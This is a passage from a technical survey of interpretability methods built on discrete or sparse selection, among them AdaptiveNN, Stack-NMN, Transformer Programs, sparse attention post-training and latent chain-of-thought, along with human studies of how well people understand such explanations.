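AdaptiveNN reduced computation most when identifying speed-limit signs in photographs taken from moving cars. The images measure 960 by 1,280 pixels, and the signs are usually tiny. AdaptiveNN used at most two patches, each covering 3% of the image, and matched the best ordinary network's 90.2% accuracy while performing 28 times fewer operations. The dataset is small, with 747 images for training and 648 for validation. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary networks are prone to overfitting here, meaning they learn accidental features of the training images. Discarding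 the scenery would reduce that risk.

Wang and colleagues also compared AdaptiveNN with the 2014 glimpse model and a successor on a search task, using simple components of similar size for all three. Each image contained six to ten scattered digits, and the model had to locate certain ones. AdaptiveNN found exactly the right digits about 90% of the time, and the older models about 20%. All three models select discretely, so the difference must come from the rest of the design and the training.

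The training method also affected accuracy. When Wang and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning with Gumbel-Softmax, the selector did little better than choosing patches at random. Bastings and colleagues had found that a relaxation beat REINFORCE on text, so neither approach is always better.

### What AdaptiveNN's patches explain

Wang and colleagues cite several results to support their claim that the chosen patches make the model's decisions interpretable. On photographs, the patches fall on informative details such as animals' heads and birds' beaks. On chest X-rays, a version trained only on whether each patient had pneumonia chose patches that matched the areas radiologists had marked. On images for which the gaze of about 60 people had been recorded, the model's patches agreed with the group's gaze at least as well as an average individual's did. When 39 judges tried to tell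 the model's patches from human gaze, they got about half right, no better than guessing.

All of this compares the patches with human behaviour or expectations, so it bears on whether the patches are plausible. The people in the gaze recordings looked freely at each image for five seconds, while the model had learned to choose patches for classification.

Accuracy rises from 74.2% to 82.2% as the model adds patches, which is better evidence that they affect the answer. But the patches are limited as an explanation, because the model reaches 74.2% with the blurred view alone and so could have labeled most images correctly without any patch. When using 2.9 billion operations per image, it answered about 14% of images without choosing a patch, so there is no selection to inspect for those images.

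As in the glimpse model, the blurred view also weakens the guarantee that unchosen parts of the image did not affect the label. It covers the whole image at about two-fifths of the original width and height, and its features go into the state that produces the label. If AdaptiveNN labels a photograph "husky" after choosing a patch on the dog's head, the snow in the background may still have contributed. The digit search is an exception, because the model used the blurred view to choose patches but answered from the patches alone.

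### What discarding itself costs

A network given the full input could in principle imitate any selector by working out which parts to keep and ignoring the rest. Discarding input therefore can't raise the best possible accuracy on a task. When a selector does better in practice, as with the traffic signs, the reason must be limited data, computing time or training methods. Mou and colleagues' table-querying experiments fit this account, since their soft network nearly caught up once it could learn from the discrete network's choices.

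Discarding parts of the input can itself lower accuracy when the kept parts don't contain everything the label depends on. Dai and Goebel's largest model lost far more accuracy on photographs in 20 classes than on photographs in 10, perhaps because a few patches are enough to tell a ship from a frog but not to make finer distinctions. Better training might have recovered part of the loss. JUMPER's slightly lower accuracy on film reviews may have a similar cause, since the model can commit to a label before it reaches a sentence that changes the review's verdict.

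A designer can reduce this loss of accuracy by letting the model keep more of the input. AdaptiveNN's accuracy rose with every added patch, and the blurred view helped it locate the object. But with each addition, more of the input could have influenced the answer, so the selection rules out less.

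## Whether people understand a model better when it shows separate steps

Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments on models or from comparisons with text that annotators marked. It doesn't show whether seeing a model's steps helps people understand the model. A few researchers have tested this by asking people to rate a model's steps or make predictions from them.

### Named operations with soft weights

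In *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks*, Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2018) built a model called Stack-NMN and had people evaluate its steps. Stack-NMN answers questions about images by running a short program of modules, which are small neural networks that each have a name and a function. Most of the tests used CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes with questions such as whether there are any spheres to the left of a small grey block.

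The modules exchange attention maps, which are grids of numbers that mark regions of the image. Find marks the objects that match certain words. Transform moves from a marked region to a related one, such as whatever is to its left. And, Or and Filter combine or narrow maps, and Scene makes a map from the image alone. Answer produces an answer from one map, and Compare does the same from two. The ninth module, NoOp, does nothing and fills the spare steps when a question needs only a few.

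A controller processes the question and outputs two sets of soft weights at each step. One set covers the modules. The other covers the words of the question and determines what the module should look for.

The memory stack stores maps until a module needs them. Each module takes its input maps from the top of the stack and puts its result back on top. For example, to answer whether a blue cube is the same size as the object to the left of a red ball, the model could take these steps:

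| Step | Module | Main words | Maps on the stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find | blue cube | blue cube |
| 2 | Find | red ball | blue cube; red ball |
| 3 | Transform | left of | blue cube; object left of the red ball |
| 4 | Compare | same size | none, because Compare outputs the answer |

At every step, the model runs all nine modules and averages the resulting stacks according to the module weights. If Find has a weight of 0.98 and Transform has 0.02, the new stack is 98% Find's result and 2% Transform's. Because the controller never makes a discrete choice, ordinary gradient descent can train the whole model.

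Earlier module networks picked one sequence of modules, called a layout. To learn well, they needed expert layouts, which are the correct sequences for the training questions. Hu and colleagues compared accuracy on CLEVR with and without expert layouts.

| Model | Choice of modules | With expert layouts | Without expert layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| N2NMN | Discrete | 83.7% | 69.0% |
| PG+EE | Discrete | 96.9% | Training did not converge |
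| TbD | Discrete | 99.1% | Not supported |
| Stack-NMN | Soft | 96.5% | 93.0% |

Without expert layouts, N2NMN has to learn its choices by reinforcement learning, which can stall when a random policy rarely earns an informative reward. Stack-NMN scored 24 points higher in this setting, but soft choice doesn't explain the whole gap, because Stack-NMN was also 12.8 points ahead when both models had expert layouts. A fairer comparison is the drop from removing the layouts, which was 14.7 points for N2NMN and 3.5 for Stack-NMN. Stack-NMN's advantage was much smaller on real photographs, where it scored 65.5% on one standard set of questions without expert layouts and N2NMN scored 64.9% with them.

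After training, Stack-NMN's soft choices were nearly discrete. On average, it put over 98% of its weight on one module at each step, or over 99.99% if it had learned from expert layouts. When Hu and colleagues forced it to use only the top module, accuracy fell from 93.0% to 90.0% without expert layouts and by just under two percentage points with them. The second drop is surprising because the other modules had so little weight, and the paper does not explain it. The drop suggests that a tiny weight in this model can still affect an answer.

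### Clearer steps, but not clearly better predictions

Hu and colleagues then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small tasks, to evaluate the steps. They used MAC, a model by Hudson and Manning, for comparison. MAC also works in steps and applies soft attention to words and image regions at each one, but it uses the same general-purpose unit every time, so its steps have no names.

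In the clarity test, workers saw 200 examples from each model, with the attention maps and the final answer, and rated how clear the model's reasoning was from 1 (unclear) to 4 (clear). In the prediction test, Hu and colleagues hid the final answer, and workers judged whether the model had answered correctly. For each model, 100 answers were right and 100 were wrong, so guessing would score 50%.

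| Model | Clarity (out of 4) | Successes and failures predicted | 95% interval | Accuracy on CLEVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack-NMN, expert layouts | 3.47 | 54.5% | 47.6–61.4% | 96.5% |
| Stack-NMN, no expert layouts | 3.33 | 62.5% | 55.8–69.2% | 93.0% |
| MAC | 2.46 | 56.5% | 49.6–63.4% | 98.9% |

People found Stack-NMN's steps much clearer than MAC's, but the evidence that they could better predict when Stack-NMN would fail is weak. Workers predicted correctly 125 times out of 200 for Stack-NMN without expert layouts and 113 times out of 200 for MAC, a difference of about 1.2 standard errors. Only the result for Stack-NMN without expert layouts has an interval that excludes chance, so its steps gave people some information about when it fails.

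Expert layouts raised the clarity rating but lowered the prediction score from 62.5% to 54.5%. Hu and colleagues suspect that the model learned to imitate the experts' layouts without solving the problem that way, which would make the steps more plausible but less faithful. The drop is only about 1.6 standard errors, so it may be chance. Even so, workers gave their highest clarity rating to a model whose failures they predicted little better than by guessing, so a feeling of clarity is not good evidence of understanding.

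The prediction test also had a much higher share of failures than normal use. Half its examples were failures, while Stack-NMN without expert layouts gets about 7% of questions wrong and MAC about 1%. In practice, someone who trusted MAC every time would be right far more often than someone who studied Stack-NMN's steps and predicted its failures as accurately as these workers did.

Both models use soft attention throughout, so discrete choice can't explain the clarity ratings. The pictures of Stack-NMN's steps showed only the module with the highest weight, so a version that picked one module at a time would have looked much the same to the workers. A more likely explanation is that people find steps named "Find" and "Compare" easier to follow than unnamed ones. The number of steps may have mattered too, since MAC always took 12, more than Stack-NMN's average. Showing people the same steps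 without the names would have separated these two explanations, but Hu and colleagues did not do this.

### When a module does not do what its name suggests

A named step is informative only if the module does what people expect from its name. In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) tested this on similar module networks. In one task, the model receives two photographs and decides whether a sentence about them is true. For "All the dogs are black", the program finds the dogs, filters them to keep the black ones, and checks whether the two counts are equal.

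Subramanian and colleagues supplied the correct program for every sentence, so the model only had to learn what each module should do. It learned this from feedback on whether its final answer was right. In their example, the model correctly answers that not all the dogs are black, but the Find module misses one of the dogs. Find was doing part of what the Filter module was supposed to do, so a person who read the program would be wrong about how the model reached its answer.

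To measure how common this is, they marked the correct output of every module for 536 examples and calculated an F1 score, from 0 to 1, for how closely the model's outputs matched. The highest possible score was 0.89, because the model could only choose from boxes that another network had drawn on the photographs. Human annotations suit this purpose because people will assume that a module called "find dogs" marks the dogs, although Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using such annotations to test faithfulness.

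| Version | Accuracy | Match with the modules' names (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Network without modules | 71.7% | |
| Modules, flexible Count | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Modules, simple Count | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Simple Count, other words hidden, extra training | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The first modular version was almost as accurate as the network without modules, but its modules rarely did what their names suggest. Its Count module received the image features as well as the output of the earlier modules, so it could perform their functions too. In one case, Find gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, yet Count produced the correct number. A simpler Count, with fewer than 300 parameters and no access to the image features, forced the earlier modules to perform more of their own functions.

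Other words in the sentence also caused modules to make errors. When a sentence mentioned llamas eating, the module that should have found llamas marked none, apparently because it was searching for llamas that were eating. Hiding the words that were not part of a module's task corrected this case. The researchers also trained Find and Filter beforehand on another data set with labelled objects. Together, these changes raised the match to 0.47 and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. The remaining errors were worst for rare objects. The score for finding safety pins was 0.05, compared with 0.71 for dogs.

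Subramanian and colleagues did not test Stack-NMN, but its Answer and Compare modules also receive image features, so they too could do work that belongs to earlier steps. This could be one reason people rated its steps as clear but had trouble predicting its failures.

Having modules that did what their names described did not consistently help the model with new kinds of problems. On photographs, the version whose modules matched their names least tended to generalise best, but on questions about text passages, training the modules on their intermediate outputs raised the score on unfamiliar types of question from 32.3 to 78.3.

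### Paths through a knowledge graph

Reinforcement learning can also produce discrete, named steps that are easy to read. A knowledge graph stores facts as links between things, such as an "instrument" link from the musician Bob Seger to "piano". If that link is missing, a model can start at Bob Seger and pick other links to follow, one at a time, until it reaches an answer, and the path it took serves as the explanation. The model earns a reward if the answer is correct.

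Lv, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Is Multi-Hop Reasoning Really Explainable?*, had people judge such reasoning paths and found more than 60% of them unreasonable. In one example, the model correctly gave the actor Chuck Connors's manner of death as "natural causes", but its path went through Los Angeles, which has no bearing on how he died. The path worked because many people are born and die in Los Angeles and most deaths are natural.

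To score many models, Lv and colleagues collected all of the about 16 million paths of up to three links that connected the two ends of a test fact. They grouped these into 96,019 rules by ignoring the particular people and places. One rule is that a person plays whatever instrument their occupation uses. Ten annotators graded each of 102,694 sample paths as reasonable (1), partly reasonable (0.5) or unreasonable (0). Each rule's score was the average of its grades.

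A model's overall score is the share of test facts for which it finds any path, multiplied by the average grade of its best paths. One rule-based system had an average grade of 80.4 out of 100 but found paths for only 10.2% of the facts, so its overall score was 8.2.

| Method | Facts with a path | Average grade | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MINERVA (reinforcement learning) | 70.7% | 28.1 | 19.8 |
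| RuleGuider (best reinforcement-learning result) | 89.3% | 34.3 | 30.6 |
| AnyBURL (mines rules from the data) | 98.9% | 38.4 | 38.0 |
| Most reasonable path available | 99.9% | 63.4 | 63.4 |

AnyBURL searches the graph for rules and ranks them by how reliably they hold, without using reinforcement learning. RuleGuider did better than most of the other reinforcement-learning models partly because its reward included the confidence of AnyBURL's rules. This fits Mou and colleagues' table experiments, where a model rewarded only for right answers did not learn the right steps.

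AnyBURL's lead may be slightly overstated, because Lv and colleagues also used AnyBURL to choose which rules to annotate and gave the others low default scores. When they had people grade a random sample of each model's paths directly, AnyBURL scored 35.9 and RuleGuider 30.1. Even the most reasonable paths available to the models averaged only 63.4, so the graph contained no good explanation for many facts.

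An unreasonable path can still be useful. Someone who checks the path through Los Angeles can see that the answer has poor support and decide not to add it to the database, which they could not do if they saw only the answer. But the path might not reveal the model's real reason for its answer. A policy could learn that "natural causes" is usually the right answer to questions about death and take any route that leads there. As with a dominant selector, the grades would not show that the model chose the answer before the path.

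### Picking out the sentence that mattered

Most people now see a model's steps in the form of a language model's chain of thought. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell how the sentences in these chains of thought depend on one another. They used reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 on 15 school-level maths problems.

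To find what caused a sentence, Levy and colleagues removed one earlier sentence at a time and had the model write the later one again. If the new version had a clearly different meaning, they counted the removed sentence as a cause. The models always chose the most probable next word, so random variation could not explain the change. In each of 50 questions, 80 people with university degrees then tried to pick the one cause from four earlier sentences, with the new version as a hint.

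Participants answered correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. A technical background, experience with AI or more time on a question made no significant difference to accuracy. On half the questions, at least 50% of the participants chose the same sentence, but that sentence was correct only 40% of the time.

One problem is about a man who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The question is which earlier sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters" depends on. The correct answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because without that sentence the model wrote a different kind of sentence next. A natural guess would be an earlier sentence that restates the distance.

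The result shows that people are poor at predicting the effect of deleting a sentence, but it does not show that they misunderstood the arithmetic or the reasoning. The problem itself also states the distance, so the model could still use it after the restatement was deleted. As with Serrano and Smith's erasures, removing one copy of repeated information can hide its importance. The test also counts a change in what the model writes next as a dependence, even if only the order of the reasoning changes.

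People were also right more often for DeepSeek-R1 (37.8%) than for Qwen-3 (20.9%, which is below chance). One model's text may thus be a better guide to its process than another's, even when both are equally readable.

### How much of the text people need

When a model selects part of a text as its rationale, people may understand a short selection less well than a longer one. Designers usually favour the shortest rationale that is enough for the predictor. *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2022) examines how rationale length affects people's understanding, using LimitedInk, a model that can select a fixed share of a text.

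They took 100 film reviews that the model had classified correctly and showed workers only the selected words, which made up 10% to 50% of each review. The workers guessed whether the full review was positive or negative. For comparison, other workers saw random stretches of the same reviews with the same total length. No one saw the same review twice, so workers couldn't piece it together from several selections. The 110 workers completed 1,169 assignments.

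When people saw only 10% of the text, they were right 61% of the time with LimitedInk's selections and 63% of the time with random words. Longer selections were more useful. The table gives F1 scores for negative reviews, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Share of the review shown | LimitedInk's selection | Random words |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.70 |
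| 50% | 0.78 | 0.70 |

Shen and colleagues conclude that people need to see about 40% of the text, after which the gains level off. Most earlier models selected only 10–30% of the text from the same reviews. The gains level off less clearly for positive reviews, where the score rose from 0.81 to 0.85 as the share of text increased from 40% to 50%.

The two-point deficit at 10% is weak evidence that the selections were worse than random words, because the reported significance test compares how often people guessed "positive" or "negative", not how often they were right. It is safer to conclude that very short selections gave people no measurable advantage. The study also covers only one data set and one selector.

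A selection can contain everything the predictor used and still leave a reader unable to judge the review, because the selected words may be uninformative to a person without their context. One of the model's short selections was "life-affirming", which sounds like praise but did not reflect the reviewer's opinion. The predictor still got the label right. Longer selections give the reader more context, but they exclude less of the input.

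### Annotators who choose different reasons

Many tests in this field compare a model's selection with the words that people marked as the right reasons. This works well only if people largely agree on those words. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines hate speech, where people often disagree about which words to mark.

Annotators marked words in two collections of social media posts, one in English and one in Portuguese. Their agreement on which words to mark, measured by Krippendorff's α, was 0.49 in English and 0.62 in Portuguese, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. In one English post, two annotators marked overlapping sets of words and chose the label "hate speech". The third also marked "idiot" and chose "offensive".

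When annotators mark different words, the usual solution is a majority vote, which keeps a word if more than half of them marked it. Muscato and colleagues compared this with graded rationales, which score each word by how many annotators marked it. They trained classifiers to match their attention weights to either the majority-vote or the graded rationales.

The paper's conclusion is that graded rationales generally give better results, but the evidence is mixed. In English, the best version trained on graded rationales matched the marked words slightly better than the one trained on majority votes, with an F1 of 0.681 against 0.651. In Portuguese, where people agreed more, the version trained on majority votes did better, with an F1 of 0.745 against 0.655. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences may be noise.

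People also disagreed when they judged a model's explanations. Five people rated the words highlighted as the model's explanations in 40 posts. For a post mocking girls who join the Boy Scouts, two people rated the explanation's plausibility 4 out of 5, and the others gave it 3, 2 and 1. The raters also scored faithfulness, meaning whether the highlighted words had probably influenced the model. They couldn't check this, so these scores are better evidence of how convincing the highlights were than of how faithful they were.

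Disagreement this large also limits earlier results. The English posts come from HateXplain, which Vashisht and Ramaswamy used to measure how well hard and soft attention focus on the right words. A model could score badly on that measure because it relied on words that only one annotator had marked.

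## Transformers with discrete attention that can be rewritten as programs

A discrete selector limits what the predictor can use, but the predictor is usually an ordinary neural network. If it receives only the word "stiff" and outputs "negative", nobody can read the steps in between. Some researchers have therefore made nearly every internal step of a transformer discrete, so they can convert the trained network into a program and read all of it.

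Much of this work builds on the method in *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023). The method starts from RASP, a 2021 programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Earlier researchers had used RASP to turn human-written programs into network weights. Friedman and colleagues instead trained a restricted transformer on examples and then converted it into Python code.

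### How a Transformer Program works

In an ordinary transformer, each position in the text has one long vector, and every attention head and feed-forward layer adds its result to that vector. The results overlap, so it is hard to tell which part supplied what. A Transformer Program has a list of separate variables at each position. The list starts with the token (the word or symbol at that position) and the position's number. Each part of the network reads a few of these variables and stores its result as a new one. Except for counts, each variable has one of a fixed number of values, eight in many of the tests.

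An attention head learns which variable to use as its query, which as its key and which to copy. It also learns a rule that pairs each query value with exactly one key value. At every position, the head finds the nearest position with the matching key and copies the chosen variable from there. If nothing matches, it copies from the start of the sequence. Some heads count the matches instead of copying. The feed-forward layers are lookup tables that turn two variables into one.

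The last stage is a classifier, which is not discrete. It gives each variable a score for every possible answer, adds up the scores for each answer and outputs the answer with the highest total.

Because discrete choices block the gradient, Friedman and colleagues trained with Gumbel-Softmax, lowering the temperature from 3.0 to 0.01. After training, they fixed each choice to its most probable option and translated each part of the network into code. The code computes the same function as the discrete network, so it faithfully describes the whole computation.

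### From an attention rule to code

The simplest example has two attention heads. The input alternates letters and digits and ends with a letter, as in "a1b2b2a". The answer is the digit that followed that letter earlier, which here is 1. The first head copies the previous token to each position, so the position of the 1 also stores "a". From the final "a", the second head finds a position that stores "a" and copies its token, 1. The program got every test example right, and a person can follow all of it.

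Sorting digits produced a less tidy program. One of its heads uses the position as the query and the token as the key. At positions 1 and 2 it finds a 1, and at positions 3 to 6 it finds a 4. Part of the generated rule looks like this:

```
if position in {1, 2}:
    return token == "1"
```

The head copies the digit it finds, and the classifier raises that digit's score at that position. For the input 3, 1, 4, 2, 4, 0, the rule gives these results:

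| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Digit the head copies | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Correct output | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The head supports the right digit at three positions and a wrong one at the other three, where the rest of the program has to outweigh it. This is a rule of thumb, not a sorting method, but it makes sense because low digits come early in a sorted list and high digits come late. The program combines many such rules in about 300 lines, plus the classifier's scores, and gets over 99% of the output digits right.

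### Accuracy and length

Friedman and colleagues tested seven small tasks on sequences of at most 16 tokens for the bracket tasks and 8 for the others. The table shows the share of output symbols that the best program got right and that program's length after automatic shortening.

| Task | Symbols right | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| Count each symbol | 100.0% | 160 |
| Sort | 99.83% | 635 |
| Reverse | 99.79% | 713 |
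| Check brackets of one type | 99.30% | 892 |
| Check brackets of two types | 99.09% | 733 |
| Count the symbols that are equally frequent | 98.40% | 423 |
| Rank symbols by frequency | 75.69% | 666 |

Standard transformers did better than Transformer Programs on most tasks. When Friedman and colleagues raised the maximum length and the number of different symbols to 16, both kinds of model became less accurate, but accuracy fell much more for the Transformer Programs. In the hardest setting, they scored over 50 points lower than the standard transformers.

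The reversing task suggests that training is the main problem. A person can solve it in three steps: copy the end marker's position to every position, subtract each position's own number, and copy the token from the resulting position. For "abbc", the end marker is at position 5, so position 1 copies from position 4, which contains "c". A Transformer Program can represent this solution at any fixed maximum length. But with 16 positions and 16 symbols, a program trained from a random start got only about 24% of the symbols right.

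Friedman and colleagues then started training with parts of the solution already in place. When they set both heads' variables and matching rules and the lookup table's inputs, two runs reached 99.9% accuracy and a third reached 80.8%. When the lookup table's inputs started at random instead, accuracy was still 94% to 95%. But it fell to between 14% and 44% when the first head's variables, the second head's variables or the second head's rule started at random. Training therefore had trouble finding the attention steps even when the rest of the solution was in place.

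On language tasks, the programs did about as well as small standard transformers. Both started from existing word vectors and had no other pretraining. When labelling names of people, places and organisations in news sentences, the program had an F1 score of 76.1, against 70.5 for the standard transformer and 66.2 for a baseline that gave each word its most common label. On four text classification tasks, the program was three points behind the standard transformer at sorting questions by topic and within a point of it on the other three. But a model that ignored word order also came within 1.2 points of the program on those three, so they hardly test whether discrete attention can replace soft attention.

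### How readable the programs are

The best sorting program has 24 attention heads, 12 lookup tables and the classifier's scores. Each head has eight query values, which makes 192 matching rules before any merging. People have written sorting and reversing programs in RASP that need only two layers and one attention head.

Part of the extra length comes from letting each query value match only one key value, a restriction meant to help readers. It makes it hard for a head to express "less than", which the human-written sorting program uses. When Friedman and colleagues allowed several matches, accuracy was similar, but they found the rules harder to understand. They acknowledge that the programs can be complicated and unintuitive, and suggest reading a large one as a collection of understandable features instead of a single algorithm.

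They did not test whether other people understand the programs. The closest thing to such a test is in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, where Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) retrained the models and tried to explain the models' errors from the code. They also counted how often the whole answer was right, since one wrong digit makes a sum wrong.

| Task | Symbols right | Whole answers right | Whole answers right after changes to training |
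|---|---|---|---|
| Count each symbol | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Check brackets of two types | 99.35% | 95.75% | 96.50% |
| Rank symbols by frequency | 82.89% | 16.45% | 57.60% |
| Add numbers of one or two digits | 75.12% | 2.73% | 76.30% |

The improvement in ranking comes from an uneven comparison. The later model was larger, its test set contained more ties, and its score was measured on the soft version of the network, before conversion to code.

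For the counting task, an automatic proof tool found an error that had not appeared on the test set, and reading the code revealed the cause. Given seven copies of 4, the program counted seven but output 6, because no training example had required the answer 7 and the classifier had no such label. Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts, retrained five models, and checked them on all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven symbols. Every model was right on every input. Few neural networks allow a check this complete, but the check depends on the inputs being short. For a related task, the proof tool needed about 100 minutes for sequences of length seven and did not finish length eight within eight hours.

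The ranking program was much harder to explain. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the correct answer is 4, 3, 1, but the program output 4, 4, 1. One head correctly counted four 4s. Without that count, the classifier's scores for the second place were 15.89 for "3" and 15.80 for "4". The count lowered the score for "3" by 8.58 and the score for "4" by only 1.45, so the program chose "4". Each step is readable, but the code doesn't show why a count of 4s should lower the score for "3" so much. The program has 96 attention and feed-forward parts and over 2,000 lines. Lee and colleagues could explain particular errors but did not work out its overall method.

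They also found that converting a soft model to discrete choices can destroy a good solution. During training on addition, one soft model got 90.5% of answers right, but the program they extracted from it at that point got 14.2%. On the task of counting equally frequent symbols, all five retrained models exceeded 99.8% accuracy while soft, but only one of the final programs kept 100%.

### Better training and shorter formulas

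In *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025) tried to make the programs more accurate and shorter. Their relaxation shifts from Gumbel-Softmax towards sparsemax during training, and their heads can blend a matching rule with graded scores. On ranking by frequency, accuracy rose from 76.4% to 80.8% while the program shrank from 1,334 lines to 894. On counting equally frequent symbols, accuracy rose from 66.8% to 91.8%, but Friedman and colleagues had already reported 98.4% for that task with the original method. When Lee and colleagues implemented these changes for the ranking task, average accuracy per symbol fell from 81.8% to 65.0%. Blended heads are also harder to read, because graded scores rank all possible matches instead of selecting one.

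*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) replaced the long lists of rules with formulas. In its Discrete Transformer, every variable is a single number. An attention head copies one number from an earlier position, and a tiny network combines two numbers into one. After training, a search program looks for a short formula that reproduces each tiny network's outputs.

One task is to output 1 if the last two binary digits differ and 0 if they are the same. The extracted code has awkward constants such as 3.57 and −0.41, but it simplifies to:

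output = current + previous − 2 × current × previous

If both digits are 1, the formula gives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, and if only one of them is 1, it gives 1. A person can check all four cases.

The extracted programs were perfectly accurate on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers. They failed badly on two, scoring 67% on dividing by three and 2% on simulating a magnetic field. On five tasks with continuous values, the typical error was below 0.01. All of these tasks are very small, and Zhang and colleagues left out those whose rules the formula search could not express. They note that tasks that combine information from many positions may need more layers as the sequence grows.

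A readable program shows how one network solves a task, but another network trained on the same data may solve it with a different program. For example, the model normally calculated the larger of two numbers from their difference. When Zhang and colleagues removed the tiny networks, the model instead learned an attention head that copies the larger number.

A transformer doesn't always have to be designed with discrete attention to be rewritten as a program. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) describes a method that recovers programs from small transformers after ordinary training. The programs were often short and readable when the model also worked on inputs longer than those in training. So far the evidence covers only small models and formal tasks.

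### Sparse attention in trained language models

In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) tried to make a large language model's internal connections few enough to trace. They fine-tuned two trained language models to use as few attention links as possible, where a link carries information from one position to another within a head. Their aim was more modest than turning a large language model into a program, which none of these experiments did.

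For each possible link, the model draws a one or a zero from a learned probability and multiplies the ordinary softmax weight by it. A zero closes the link completely, and open links keep their soft weights. Training adjusts the model to minimise this quantity:

expected number of open links + λ × (prediction loss − target loss)

The factor λ rises when the loss is above the target and falls when it is below, so training keeps closing links until closing more would make the model's predictions too poor.

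| | GPT-2 | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 7 billion |
| Length of training texts | 64 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Loss before | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Links left open | 0.22% | 0.44% |

Both models ended within 0.01 of their targets. A 0.04 increase in loss corresponds to a relative drop of about 4% in the probability of the correct next token, so the decline was small. In GPT-2, a head had fewer than ten open links on average for a 64-token text.

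Draye and colleagues then looked for circuits, the sets of internal parts that produce a particular behaviour. They kept the most important parts, froze the rest and counted how many were needed to account for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. To copy the next letter of a repeated series, the sparse GPT-2 needed 9 heads, compared with 61 in the original. Across the standard circuit tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links.

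Closed links also make it easier to trace how one internal feature affects another. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five attention heads carried most of the influence from "large" to the answer "small" in the sparse GPT-2, compared with more than forty in the original. The analysis took minutes instead of hours because a closed link needs no calculation. It covered only GPT-2, since the necessary tools would have taken too much compute to train for OLMo.

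A word can still have influence when its link is closed, just as it can when sparsemax gives it zero weight. Draye and colleagues warn against treating sparse circuits as complete explanations. They measured the circuits' size but did not test whether people understood them better.

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists the need to fine-tune a trained model as the main limitation of this approach. This is a limitation because a circuit in the fine-tuned sparse model may not exist in the original, even if both models give the same answers. In a toy example, Draye and colleagues trained two small transformers, one ordinary and one sparse, to add two-digit numbers. Both got the sums right, but the ordinary one spread information over all the positions, while the sparse one attended first to the digits it had to add and then to the carry only if there was one.

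A related method sets most of a network's weights to zero, rather than its attention links. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports circuits about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with a similar loss. Disabling a circuit's few parts severely reduced performance on its task, so the rest of the model could not fully replace it.

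## Written steps, image crops and continuous thoughts in current reasoning models

Researchers have so far extracted readable programs only from small models, but most large language models now produce another kind of readable step by writing out their reasoning before they answer. Each token (a word or part of a word) in that reasoning is a discrete choice. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, draws one, discards the rest and uses the chosen token as its next input.

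A chain of thought is therefore a form of sequential selection in which the model selects its next word rather than a part of the input. This excludes much less information than a rationale or a glimpse does. The model can still use the whole question while it writes, and its attention heads can copy information from the internal vectors at earlier positions, which contain more than the words do.

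Written steps limit how long a calculation can stay hidden. The last layer at one position can affect the first layer at the next only through the chosen token. A calculation with more successive steps than the model has layers must therefore pass through the written tokens, though those tokens need not describe it.

Since 2024, researchers have tried replacing the chosen token with a representation that discards less information, hoping to let the model consider several lines of reasoning at once. According to *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), committing to one path allows precise computation but risks early mistakes.

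### One step in three versions

Suppose a model has to decide whether Rex is a blicket. Rex is a dax, every dax is both a wug and a zug, and every wug is a blicket. The model has written "Rex is a" and gives "wug" a probability of 0.6 and "zug" 0.4. For simplicity, the model represents "wug" by the vector (1, 0) and "zug" by (0, 1), though real vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries.

| Method | Next input | In the example |
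|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | The vector of one drawn token | (1, 0) three times in five, (0, 1) otherwise |
| Soft Thinking | Σₖ pₖeₖ, the average of all token vectors eₖ, weighted by their probabilities pₖ | (0.6, 0.4) every time |
| Coconut | h, the output of the model's last layer | Any vector, such as (0.3, −1.2) |

*Soft Thinking* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) applied the second method to existing models without any training. This method is soft attention over the vocabulary instead of the mosaic's segments. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, short for "Chain of Continuous Thought". An ordinary model uses h to calculate next-token probabilities, but Coconut skips that calculation and feeds h straight back in, so the input need not resemble any word or blend of words. In both methods,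 the model returns to ordinary tokens for its answer.

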